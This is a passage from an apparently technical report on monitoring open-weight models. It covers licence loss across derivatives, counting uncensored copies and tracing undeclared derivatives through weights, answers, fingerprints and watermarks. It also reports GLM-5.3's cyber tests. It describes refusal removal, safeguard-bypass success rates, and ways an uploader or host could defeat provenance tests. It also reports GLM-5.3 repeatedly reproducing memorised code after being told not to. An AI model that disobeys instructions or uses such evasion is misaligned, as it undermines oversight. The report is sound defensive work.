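The trees are only as accurate as the declarations they are built from. Where a declaration is missing, similar descriptions are a poor guide to parentage. Laufer and colleagues found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent have metadata more like each other's than like the parent's. A child's model card is also about half as long as its parent's on average, and about 30 per cent of derivatives have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

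### How licence terms disappear along the chain

Some developers attach conditions to their weights, such as a ban on surveillance or malware. Fine-tuning passes on the model's abilities automatically, but the conditions stay visible only if each uploader copies them into the new model's record. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how often uploaders do so. In a snapshot of all 2,142,823 public models on Hugging Face in October 2025, they found 1,916 models at the top of their family trees with licences that restricted harmful uses. They then checked the licences of 133,812 descendants, up to ten steps away.

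The share of descendants whose records still showed such restrictions halved every 1.31 steps. On the fitted curve, about 59 per cent still show them after one step, 35 per cent after two and 20 per cent after three.

Xu and colleagues also asked whether an outsider could tell from the public record what restrictions, if any, applied to a model. This was possible for 38 per cent of models after one step, more than half at some of the next three steps, 26 per cent at six steps and 9 per cent at seven. They call the depth at which the share drops below 20 per cent the "governance horizon", and place it at seven steps.

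The 38 per cent figure matters more to most monitors, because people mainly use models close to the original. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 7 per cent of Hugging Face downloads to models with "2+ series of derivations". A monitor can lose track of the terms at the first step of derivation, where most of the downloads are.

Many uploaders also replace the licence with a looser one. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found different licences in 15 per cent of them. Most changes were from restrictive or commercial licences towards open ones. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include Google's terms, yet the most common replacements were Apache 2.0 and MIT, which contain no such terms. Hassan (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, calls this "license laundering" and also applies the term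 to models and datasets that start with no declared licence and acquire one further down the chain. Hassan cites a finding that 65 per cent of the models on Hugging Face have no recognisable licence tag.

If somebody uploaded a derivative of GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, a very large hosting company, even a careful one, could start serving it without learning of the security review that Z.ai's licence requires. The company might still have the same legal duty, but Xu and colleagues measured only what the public can see, not which terms a court would enforce. A monitor should therefore take the terms from the original model and record any derivative that states different terms.

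Platforms could slow this loss, but how much depends on the rule they choose. Xu and colleagues simulated a rule under which a derivative with no stated licence inherits the strictest licence among its parents. This did not move the horizon until the platform applied it to more than half of the gaps, because many families have no licence anywhere upstream to inherit. Requiring every uploader to declare a licence worked better, moving the horizon to almost 20 steps on average when the platform enforced the rule for three quarters of the gaps. However, the simulation counted a model with nothing to inherit as restricted, which completes the record without recovering what the original developer wanted.

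### A procedure for counting derivatives

A monitor should write down the search terms, the date and the sorting rules before starting, so that others can check the count. The work has five steps.

1. Crawl the declared lineage. Collect every model that names the original as its parent, then every model that names one of those, and continue until no new ones appear. Read the model cards as well, because some uploaders name the parent only in a sentence such as "fine-tuned from" followed by a link.
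2. Search names, tags and cards for words that suggest missing safeguards. This finds models whose uploaders advertise the change but leave the parent blank. Store the results of each search term separately, to see later which terms bring in rubbish.
3. Sort the results by type: newly altered models, compressed copies, merges, adapters and false hits.
4. Run a random sample of the models on a fixed set of harmful requests and record each refusal rate. Run the original on the same requests for comparison.
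5. Repeat the whole search on a schedule, daily in the first weeks and less often later, and keep every old snapshot.

For the first step, Xu and colleagues wrote software that reads tags, model cards and name endings such as "-GGUF". It ignores tables of test scores, where a card may mention a dozen unrelated models for comparison. They compared the software's results with GPT-5's judgements on 417 repositories. The software scored 94 per cent on a measure that penalises both missed and false links, and 85 per cent when the type of change also had to match. So a monitor can build the tree automatically but should check the type of change for any derivative that matters.

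The choice of search terms strongly affects the second step. Sokhansanj used 18, among them "uncensored", "unfilter", "jailbreak" and "roleplay". 10a Labs used 55, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and also reviewed everything 15 prolific accounts had published. GPT-5 sorted the resulting 17,727 candidates and rejected 30.3 per cent as false hits, so a raw search total can be far too high. No person checked GPT-5's sorting against a reference set, and 10a Labs did not measure how many real cases it missed.

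The random sample in the fourth step should include derivatives that nobody has labelled as uncensored. Suppose a model has 5,000 declared derivatives without that label, and a tester runs 200 of them chosen at random. If 12 comply with nearly every harmful request, the best estimate is that 6 per cent of the 5,000, or 300 models, would do the same. The sample is small, so the true number could easily be from about 170 to 510. Some of these models will have lost their refusals by accident, so the estimate does not show how many were modified deliberately to remove them.

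Model size limits this kind of testing. 10a Labs found that 41 per cent of the models in its collection had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer. Running GLM-5.3 takes at least 217 GB, according to the German site KIberblick's *GLM-5.3*, and testing 200 derivatives of that size would be expensive. A monitor may have to test a smaller sample and accept a wider margin of error.

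Sokhansanj ran the kind of test a monitor would run, using 50 harmful requests on 20 modified models and 5 unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied 80.0 per cent of the time and the unmodified ones 19.2 per cent. Sokhansanj picked one model from each family, favouring large and recent ones, rather than sampling at random, so the result doesn't show what share of all 8,608 repositories really lack refusals.

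The same study found that results depend heavily on which model grades the answers. Sokhansanj marked 300 answers by hand and compared five language models as graders. GPT-5 matched the human verdict on compliance 99.7 per cent of the time, but Llama 3.3 70B matched it only 68.3 per cent of the time. If a monitor changes graders between two rounds, the measured refusal rate may jump even though the models being tested have not changed.

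Old snapshots provide a record of models that are later removed. When 10a Labs collected its data, an account called Triangle104 had published 936 compressed copies of uncensored models. The account's profile and models later disappeared from Hugging Face. Anyone who started counting after that would not have known that the copies had existed or which models to look for elsewhere.

### What the large counts found

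| Source | Period | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laufer and colleagues | Published August 2025 | All public models on Hugging Face | 1.86 million models |
| Sokhansanj | To 9 September 2025 | Text-generating models that matched 18 search terms | 8,608 repositories |
| Xu and colleagues | October 2025 | All public models on Hugging Face | 2.14 million models, with 1.03 million links between parents and children |
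| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Results of a wider search, after GPT-5 had sorted them | 12,360 repositories: 3,471 uncensored originals, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets |

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored", "abliterated" or "heretic". ("Abliterated" refers to one method of removing refusals, and Heretic is a tool that automates it.) This is about half of 10a Labs' total from four months earlier, but it doesn't show a decline, because the July figure covers tagged models, while 10a Labs also searched names and descriptions, went through whole accounts and included datasets.

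For the same reason, the difference between Sokhansanj's 8,608 and the 12,360 should not be read as growth. The 10a Labs data provide better evidence of growth because the method stays the same throughout. Uploaders published about 89 uncensored originals a month in the 22 months before Heretic came out in late 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. Some of the increase may be due to easier detection, because people who use Heretic often put its name on the result.

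Sokhansanj's 8,608 repositories were about 0.4 per cent of the models on Hugging Face. Together they had 43.1 million downloads, close to the 38.4 million for a single popular model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Three accounts published 52 per cent of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found. The largest, mradermacher, takes public requests for models to convert and had 21.5 per cent of the downloads in Sokhansanj's data. Another account, huihui-ai, published 192 uncensored originals, from which other people made about 1,800 compressed copies. A monitor that checks a handful of accounts every day can therefore see a large share of new copies soon after they appear. This works less well for new originals, because 61 per cent of the accounts that produced any had produced only one.

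A model may have many uncensored derivatives simply because it is popular. Chinese models rose from 1 per cent of new uploads in the 10a Labs data in early 2024 to 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, mostly because of Alibaba's Qwen family. 10a Labs attributes this to Qwen's wide use, not to a preference for Chinese models. To compare how often people tamper with different models' safeguards, a monitor should divide each model's number of uncensored derivatives by its total number of derivatives.

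### How soon the first uncensored version appears

An uncensored version of GLM-5.3 appeared within about a day of the model's release at most. Z.ai released the weights on 28 August 2026, and dealignai's page for its uncensored version lists its latest update as 29 August. The interval may be shorter, because dealignai could have posted the page before that update and someone else may have published an uncensored version sooner. dealignai also reports that its version scores within about 1.5 percentage points of the original on a test of general knowledge, but a monitor would need to check this.

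Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and by 11 November an uploader called Audnai was advertising an "unrestricted" version, according to Stokel-Walker. Audnai had also uploaded a version of GLM-5.3 and claimed that it refused 7.5 per cent of harmful requests.

These two large models attracted a lot of attention, so they may not be typical. But uploaders now post derivatives of smaller models quickly too. 10a Labs found that one account, MuXodious, had posted derivatives from 72 families of base models in 79 days.

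To measure the interval, a monitor needs to know when the public could first download the original and when the first derivative became public, and must test whether that derivative complies with harmful requests. The creation date alone is unreliable, as it was for GLM-5.3 itself. If no such derivative has turned up after 30 days, the correct entry is "more than 30 days, within the limits of the search". With gaps this short, a monitor who first searches a week after release will usually be too late to record the date.

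### Estimating what the search missed

Comparing two searches gives a rough idea of how many derivatives both of them missed. Suppose one search finds 400 uncensored derivatives of a model and another finds 300, with 120 on both lists. Together they have found 580 different models. The first search caught 120 of the 300 models on the second list, which is 40 per cent. If it caught the same share of all the uncensored derivatives that exist, its 400 are 40 per cent of the total, and the total is 1,000:

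total ≈ (400 × 300) / 120 = 1,000

About 420 models would then be on neither list. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Chance alone gives the estimated total a 95 per cent range of roughly 880 to 1,110.

The calculation assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that a model found by one is no more likely than any other model to be found by the second. Searches of a hosting platform rarely meet this condition because they tend to rely on the same clues. Both are likely to find a model with "uncensored" in its name, an English description and a well-known uploader, and to miss one with a neutral name and an empty card. The two lists therefore overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the estimate too low.

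In an extreme case, 1,000 derivatives have revealing names and another 1,000 have neutral ones. Two keyword searches find 400 and 300 of the first group, with 120 in common, and none of the second. The formula gives an estimate of 1,000 derivatives, half the true total.

Other mistakes raise the estimate. If one search uses English terms and the other Chinese terms, the lists may share only 40 models, which raises the estimate to 3,000. False hits also raise it. Suppose that 30 per cent of each list is false, about the rate 10a Labs found among its candidates, and that no false hit appears on both lists. Removing them cuts the lists to 280 and 210 but leaves the overlap at 120, so the estimate falls from 1,000 to 490. The monitor should therefore run both searches on the same day, decide whether a compressed copy counts as a separate model, and remove false hits before calculating the estimate.

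After that cleaning, the main remaining problem is usually that the searches rely on the same clues, so it is safest to treat the result as a minimum. A second search that uses different evidence helps more than a longer list of keywords. For example, one search could use names and tags, while the other runs refusal tests on a random sample of the declared family tree and scales the result up to the whole tree. Both searches would miss a derivative with a neutral name and a blank base-model field. A monitor can connect such a derivative to the original only by examining its weights or answers.

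## Identify derivatives that do not name their origin

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that more than 60 per cent of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. A monitor can often trace these models anyway, because few people can afford to train a large model from scratch, and those who adapt somebody else's usually leave most of it intact.

| Method | What the tester needs | Who can run it |
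|---|---|---|
| Compare weights | The files of both models | Anyone, if the derivative's files are public |
| Compare answers | An API for the suspect model, plus the original and some unrelated models | Anyone who can pay for the requests |
| Plant a secret prompt and response | The secret and, for most versions, only an API | The developer, or someone it trusts with the secret |
| Watermark the output | The secret key and enough text from the suspect model | The developer, or someone it trusts with the key |

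Developers have to build secret prompts and watermarks into the weights before release. If a model is already public without them, a monitor can only compare its weights or answers with those of a suspected derivative.

### Comparing weights

The distance between two models' weights does not reliably show whether one was derived from the other, because fine-tuning can move weights a long way. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) measured the distance from Llama 2 7B to 14 models with the same architecture. The three unrelated models were 115 to 145 units away. The 11 derivatives were 0.7 to 189 units away, and one was further than any of the unrelated models, so no cut-off could have separated the two groups.

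Better tests look for patterns that further training disturbs less. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool works in four steps:

1. It reads the header of each model file, which lists the matrices of weights, and matches them by function.
2. It downloads 32 short blocks of numbers from each matrix, at the same positions in both models.
3. It compares the samples in four ways. One checks whether the two sets of numbers point in the same direction, which gives a score near 1 for close relatives and near 0 for strangers. Another checks whether the spread of the weights rises and falls in the same way from layer to layer.
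4. It combines the results into a probability, and reports a match only at 90 per cent or more.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, this takes about two minutes on an ordinary computer and reads at most 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte file. The tool identified the correct parent for all 13 derivatives in its main test, and none of 107 unrelated pairs reached the threshold. Compression did little to hide a model's origin. A 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 for direction when compared with the original and 0.003 when compared with an unrelated model of the same shape.

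The tool can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model. Most merging methods roughly average the parents' weights, so a sample from the merged model is roughly the same average of samples from the parents, and the tool can solve for the proportions. The maker of Monarch-7B had published proportions of 36, 34 and 30 per cent, and the tool estimated 37.1, 34.7 and 29.1. But the user has to supply a list of possible parents, and if the list is incomplete, the estimates can be meaningless.

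*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) offers a firmer statistical test of whether two models started training from independent random weights. The test simulates copies of each model that would have been equally likely if the two were independent, then checks whether the real pair is more alike than the copies are. This gives an exact probability of seeing so much similarity by chance, which holds whatever data the models were trained on. Among 210 pairs drawn from 21 open-weight models, the paper's tests identified every related pair.

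Weight comparison can still fail when a model's structure has changed substantially. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. *AttnDiff* (2026) reports that weight-based similarity scores collapsed after aggressive pruning, which deletes whole blocks of weights. Its own method runs both models and compares which parts of the input they attend to, and its similarity scores stayed above 0.98 after the same pruning. An uploader who wants to hide a model's origin can also reorder or rotate its weights without changing its answers, which defeats three of the four measures in Bin Adil and Aamir's tool.

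Comparing weights cannot detect distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers, because the new model does not reuse the original's weights.

### Comparing answers

If a company offers a suspect model only through an API, outsiders can still see whether it answers like the model they think it came from. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, do this as follows:

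1. Choose short random prompts with no obvious continuation. "To be or not to" would be useless, because nearly every model continues it with "be".
2. Send them to the suspect, to the possible parent and to a set of unrelated control models, and record the first token of each answer.
3. Calculate how often the suspect's token matches that of each other model.
4. Report a derivative only if the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with every control.

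The controls are essential because no fixed level of agreement proves descent. Two medical models may agree often just because both learned from medical text, so the controls for a medical model should include other medical models. When the researchers used only four controls, chosen at random from a varied collection, fewer than 10 per cent of the reported matches were correct.

The test found 80 to 90 per cent of the derivatives when it used full sets of controls and 3,000 prompts, and 90 to 95 per cent of the matches it reported were correct. The study covered more than 600 models, none with more than 4 billion parameters. Choosing prompts on which known models disagree reduced the number of prompts needed to about 500.

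In the larger of two collections, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised the share of derivatives found from 56 to 77 per cent, but lowered the share of matches that were correct from 95 to 92 per cent. A more sensitive test also picks up faint similarities between models that have no common origin.

Newer tests use fewer prompts or examine the answers more closely. *SetPrint* (2026) swaps letters in a few words of each prompt and compares how the models' answers change. It needs 200 answers from each model and was tested on 13 source models and 149 possible derivatives. *Stemma* (2026) uses the probabilities that the original model assigns to each possible next token, so the tester needs fuller access to the original than to the possible derivative.

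Both *Stemma* and Nikolić et al. assume that nobody is trying to evade the test. A host that recognised the test prompts could answer them differently. *SoK* (2025), a survey of these methods, points out that even an honest host changes the answers by adding standing instructions or letting the model look things up.

Comparing answers could in principle detect distillation, since the new model has learned to imitate the old one. The survey's collection of test models includes distilled ones for this reason. But a tester could not tell from a match whether someone had copied the weights or only trained a new model on the answers.

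### Planting a secret prompt and response

A developer can also train a model to give a particular answer to a prompt that nobody would type by accident. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* used ten prompts made from jumbled classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens, all with the Japanese word for hedgehog as the answer. The developer trains the model on these pairs, mixed with ordinary examples to keep its other output coherent, and then publishes it. Later, the developer sends the secret prompts to a suspected derivative and counts how often it gives the planted answer. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on the pairs took less than a minute on one processor.

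The researchers planted the pairs in 11 models and fine-tuned these into 51 derivatives. In one version, all ten pairs survived in every derivative, but checking for them requires the derivative's files. A simpler version works through an API, but only 32 to 44 per cent of the pairs survived in most models. More pairs survived when the researchers wrapped the secret in an ordinary-looking conversation. In a smaller test of 12 derivatives, 11 kept every pair and one kept three quarters.

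Later studies disagree about how durable these pairs are. *DNF* (2026) found that all of them survived two further rounds of fine-tuning, on 5,000 examples each. *KinGuard* (2026) fine-tuned on up to 52,000 examples and found them unreliable. *CTCC* (2025) reports that they vanished completely from Llama 2 and Llama 3, possibly because it planted them by training a small set of extra weights rather than the whole model. Differences in the amount of later training and the method of planting probably explain much of the disagreement. Results for merging also conflict, as the pairs disappeared quickly in *KinGuard*'s tests but held up fairly well in *DNF*'s. Each paper promotes a rival method, so a developer should test its own fingerprint on its own model before relying on it.

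Compression seems to be less of a problem, since *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) found that its planted pairs still worked in compressed copies. The pairs would probably not survive distillation, because a new model could learn the secret answer only if its training examples happened to include the secret prompt.

Once a developer shows a secret prompt to a court or a journalist, every other host can block it, so the developer needs many such prompts and should reveal them one at a time. It should also give them to a trusted third party before releasing the model. Otherwise, it could find a prompt that happens to produce an odd answer from someone else's model and claim to have planted it.

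### Watermarking

A watermark marks everything the model writes. In the most common scheme, a secret key splits the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens. The split changes after each token, and the model picks green tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can count the green tokens and calculate whether there are more than chance would produce.

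API providers add the watermark as the model generates text, using software that an open-weight user can leave out. A developer who publishes weights must therefore build the watermark into them, usually by training the model to imitate a watermarked copy of itself. Another scheme, GaussMark, adds a small secret pattern of random noise to some of the weights and later checks whether a text fits that pattern.

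*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such marks survive changes to the model. The researchers watermarked Llama 2 7B, altered it in several ways and generated 100 texts of 200 tokens with each version. The table shows the percentage of texts in which they detected the mark, with the detector set to wrongly flag 5 per cent of unmarked texts.

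| Change to the model | Green-token watermark | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 99 |
| Compressed to 4 bits per weight | 98–99 | 95–97 |
| Half the weights set to zero | 98–100 | 91–97 |
| Merged equally with the unmarked original | 50 | 68 |
| Fine-tuned on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55 | 66 |
| Fine-tuned on general web text, 2,500 steps | 22 | 29 |

Compression is designed to preserve a model's behaviour, so it preserves the watermark too. Fine-tuning on ordinary text teaches the model to write without the watermark, so people who adapt a model for their own work can remove it without meaning to.

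The same laboratory later simulated a merge at every step of the watermark training, which raised detection after one common kind of merge by 25 percentage points on average (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026, *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*). Fine-tuning still cut detection from about 98 per cent to 15–25 per cent on the subject of the new training and 28–40 per cent on other subjects. *OpenStamp* (2026), which proposes a more durable watermark, also found that fine-tuning weakened every watermark it tested.

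A weakened watermark is nearly useless for tracing a single email but may still identify a model from many texts. Suppose a monitor gets 100 texts from a suspect model and the detector flags 22. It would flag about 5 from an unmarked model, and the chance of 22 or more would be well under one in a million if the texts were independent. The monitor should run the same detector on unrelated models, in case it normally flags more than 5 in 100 of their texts.

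Watermarks are also the most likely of these marks to carry over to a distilled model. Gloaguen and colleagues describe planting a watermark by training a model on watermarked text, and a person who distils a watermarked model does much the same thing without meaning to. Gloaguen and colleagues did not measure how often this happens by accident.

### False alarms among 10,000 uploads

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 new uploads are undeclared derivatives of the model a monitor is following. A test catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest:

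- 95 per cent of 200 = 190 correct flags
- 1 per cent of 9,800 = 98 false alarms

About a third of the test's flags (98 of 288) are wrong, even though the test sounds very accurate. If only 20 of the uploads were derivatives, it would find 19 of them and raise about 100 false alarms, so five in six flags would be wrong.

Published results rarely show that a test is accurate enough for such a search. Bin Adil and Aamir found no false alarms in 107 unrelated pairs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.8 per cent (three divided by 107). At that rate, the 9,800 unrelated uploads would produce about 270 false alarms, more than the number of real derivatives. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 unrelated pairs with no false alarms.

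Nikolić and colleagues report that 90 to 95 per cent of their matches were correct, but this would not carry over to the 10,000 uploads either, because 383 of the 531 models in their larger collection were derivatives. With 2,000 prompts, their test would have made about 295 correct matches there and 26 wrong ones. If all 26 wrong matches involved the 148 models that were not derivatives, the false-alarm rate was about 17 per cent. At that rate, the test would raise some 1,700 false alarms on the 10,000 uploads to find 154 derivatives. This is a worst case, since some of the errors were probably real derivatives matched to the wrong parent.

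A second test on the flagged models helps a great deal if its mistakes have different causes from the first test's. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of derivatives and wrongly flags 1 per cent of unrelated models. Of the 288 flagged uploads, it would confirm 171 real derivatives and wrongly confirm about one unrelated model. It makes sense to compare answers first and weights second, because similar training data can make unrelated models answer alike but doesn't affect Zhu and colleagues' test of the weights. Two tests that both compare answers would remove fewer errors.

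A monitor who sent a takedown notice for every flag in the first example would wrongly accuse 98 uploaders. A single flag justifies looking more closely and asking the uploader, but not a removal request or a public accusation. Bin Adil and Aamir have their tool report only that a model's weights are "statistically consistent with derivation" from another's, and show how unrelated models score on the same measure. The tool reports a contradiction only when the uploader has named a different parent, not when the uploader has named none.

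A dispute in July 2025 shows why similarity scores should be compared with those of unrelated models. An anonymous group published a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. People argued for days about what the number meant until they saw that unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's, the group's analysis went offline, and no neutral party could repeat it.

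### What a match leaves open

A match shows that two models are related, but not always how. Similarity is symmetric, so the monitor needs release dates to tell parent from child. Two models may also share an ancestor. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 have the same base model, so a derivative of either may resemble both. A monitor could then hold an uploader to the licence of a model they never used. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports a tie when two close relatives score almost equally.

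A match doesn't identify the person who made the derivative, because everyone who downloads a public model gets the same file, with the same secrets and watermark. Whoever uploaded the derivative may have copied it from somewhere else. A developer that sends weights to a few vetted testers before release could plant a different secret in each copy, which would show whose copy had leaked, though not who leaked it.

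Identifying a model's origin also does not show who used it or how. A watermark in a fraudulent email links the text to a model that anyone can download, but it does not identify the sender and gives no grounds for blaming the developer.

A match doesn't show whether a derivative is dangerous. A translation tool and an uncensored chatbot may match the same parent equally well. Even a derivative that closely resembles a safe original may be dangerous, because a small change to the weights can remove a model's refusals. One fine-tuned version of Llama 2 differed so little from the original that Bin Adil and Aamir's tool misclassified it as a compressed copy. A monitor has to run the model to find out what such a change has done.

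## Re-test the model and look for misuse without usage logs

A test result for a published model goes out of date even if nobody changes the weights. Z.ai measured GLM-5.2 at 77.2 per cent on the flaw-finding test CyberGym. The Chinese security company NSFOCUS reported 93.63 per cent, or about 250 more of the 1,507 tasks, after putting the model inside its own agent system (software that lets a model run programs, read the results and try again). That score is also well above the 84.5 per cent that Z.ai reported for its next model, GLM-5.3.

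NSFOCUS was promoting its own product, and the two companies may have given the model different amounts of time, so better tools may not explain the whole difference. But anyone who relied on Z.ai's figure would have underestimated what a skilled team could do with a model whose weights were already public.

### Why the risk changes when the weights do not

NSFOCUS attributes its result to workflows that encode the expertise of its own attack specialists. Such tools keep improving, and each improvement applies to every model people have already downloaded. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking ability of AI models, reported in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* that newer models with better agent software had begun to solve private challenges on which success had been close to zero. Both the models and the software had improved, so this doesn't isolate the effect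 of the software. The models still struggled in noisy, open-ended settings and needed people to set their main objectives.

Further training can bring out abilities that the original release did not show, as it did between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. According to eWeek, those gains came from more reinforcement learning and from artificial practice environments. A developer who builds a derivative model could use the same methods and keep the result private.

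Cheaper hardware lets an attacker try more often. Suppose one attempt in ten succeeds and the attacker can afford ten attempts. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. If the price of computing halves, the same money buys 20 attempts and the chance rises to about 88 per cent. This calculation assumes that attempts on the same target are independent. In practice, the model fails every time on some targets, so the real gain would be smaller.

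The risk can also fall as computer owners install fixes for the flaws the model can exploit, or if attackers switch to a stronger downloadable model. A monitor who re-tests only when something alarming happens will miss the drop and may spend money watching a model that no longer poses much risk.

### When to test again

| Event | What to test |
|---|---|
| New agent software greatly raises the scores of a similar model | The original model, with that software |
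| A derivative becomes popular, or its maker describes new training in a dangerous subject | The derivative's refusals and its ability in that subject |
| Someone publishes a version that runs on much cheaper hardware | How much ability survives, and what each attempt costs |
| Someone publishes a new way past the refusals | The original and its most popular derivatives |
| A stronger downloadable model comes out | Both models on the same tests, to see what the older one still adds |
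| Investigators tie an incident to the model | The abilities the attacker used |

Monitors will miss some of these events, so they also need to re-test on fixed dates. Testing after a week, after a month and then every three months would be a reasonable start for a model with serious hacking ability. A model that was far below the danger level before release needs less testing.

Each round of testing should include two set-ups. One keeps the same tools, instructions, time limits and grader as earlier rounds, so that the monitor can compare a derivative with the original. The other uses the best tools available at the time, which gives a better estimate of current risk. If a monitor upgrades the tools and reports a single number, readers can't tell whether the new derivative is more capable or the tester has become better at using it.

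Some of the tests should stay private. Once the tasks and solutions are online, developers of derivative models may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores will then overstate how well those models handle unfamiliar problems.

### What outside testers found in GLM-5.3

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September 2026, 20 days after the weights came out. It described the model as the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber tasks and put it about four months behind leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Barry estimated a longer gap of six to seven months, but the two estimates used different sets of tests, and neither is precise enough for month-by-month planning.

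Scores for building attacks are easy to misread. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, explains that the model's 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench is an average of how far it got on 41 tasks, with credit for every capability it achieved in any of three revisions of a task. The score is not the percentage of attacks it completed. CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3 is clearer because it lists how many tasks reached each milestone on the way to a working attack. Kimi K3's overall score of 32 per cent doesn't show whether it finished any attack. A monitor who wants to know whether a model can finish an attack needs the count for the last milestone.

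#### Anthropic's study

Anthropic's study, which Fasano and colleagues published on 29 September, counted working attacks rather than partial progress. GLM-5.3 built a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts (12 per cent) and Claude Mythos Preview in 56 (14 per cent), according to *GLM-5.3*, an article on the blog of the hosting company Donweb. If the attempts were independent, the 95 per cent range for the difference would run from 3 points in GLM-5.3's favour to 6 points in Mythos Preview's, so the study does not show that either model was better. The range would be wider if the testers made repeated attempts on the same targets.

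By then Anthropic also had a better model than Mythos Preview. Its later Mythos 5 scored 78 per cent on ExploitBench, well above GLM-5.3. The study therefore supports the claim that a downloadable model had caught up with Mythos Preview, which caused alarm after its announcement in April, but not that open models had caught up with the frontier.

The researchers also tried simple techniques for bypassing the safeguards. These worked on GLM-5.3 between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but never on safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the cyber capabilities available to malicious people, but that defenders can also benefit from the model.

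Anthropic sells closed models, so it gains if customers and governments see open ones as reckless. Anyone with enough hardware can download GLM-5.3 and repeat that half of the comparison, but outsiders can't easily test Mythos Preview because Anthropic restricts access to it. The finding on safeguards is more plausible than a competitor's claim usually is, because CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had already noted in July that people who host the earlier model themselves can get round its safeguards.

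Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026), an automated French summary of an article in The Decoder, reports that the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40 at Z.ai's API prices. The weights of Flash were public before Z.ai released those of GLM-5.3, so Z.ai's two-week delay did not keep every model with this kind of ability out of circulation. But a single success does not show what an attack usually costs. If only one attempt in eight worked and each cost $20.40, a working attack would cost about $163 on average, which is still very little.

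#### Irregular's tests

Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks that drew on real incidents, each with several interdependent stages. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* explains that these scenarios are meant to measure planning and recovery from mistakes, because tests made of isolated tasks leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. GLM-5.3 completed three of the scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, but the two sets of scenarios were not identical.

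"At least once" doesn't show how reliable the model is. A model that succeeds once in twenty tries would get the same credit for the scenario as one that succeeds every time. An attacker who can retry quietly may need only one success, but someone attacking a well-defended company may be caught on the first failure.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular used the official weights, with the safety training intact, and the model refused none of the tasks. If the original model already complies, a monitor who watches only uncensored derivatives would miss misuse of the original. Anthropic's researchers still needed techniques to get past refusals, but this doesn't contradict Irregular's result, because whether a model refuses depends heavily on how people describe the task.

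In other tests, Irregular hid flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs whose transcripts were reviewed, the model had used code it remembered from training. The remembered code gave it an early clue in some of these runs and only confirmed what it had already found in others. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this. When Irregular then explicitly told the model not to reproduce code from memory, it still repeatedly did so word for word.

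Because GLM-5.3 relies partly on memory, the scores may overstate how well it would find flaws in software it has never seen. They may be fairly accurate for popular open-source programs, though, because a real attacker would benefit from the model's memory too. A monitor can separate memory from skill only by reading transcripts and including code written after the model's training. Irregular had seen closed models rely on memory in the same way, so the problem isn't unique to GLM-5.3.

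Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that the institute found the model more than twice as capable of writing attack code as its predecessor. Z.ai's ExploitBench scores had shown a similar improvement. The institute sells neither model, so its result makes the size of the improvement more credible.

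### Signs of real use

None of these tests shows whether anyone has used GLM-5.3 in an attack. Even organisations that run their own AI systems find it difficult to monitor real use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4), published in March 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), of which CAISI is part, lists problems practitioners face, including logs scattered across many systems, poor arrangements for sharing information and a lack of trusted standards. When people download the weights and run the model themselves, any logs belong to people the monitor doesn't know, many of whom keep none. Sharing information therefore matters more, because the monitor has to piece together evidence that other people found.

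#### Malware that names its model

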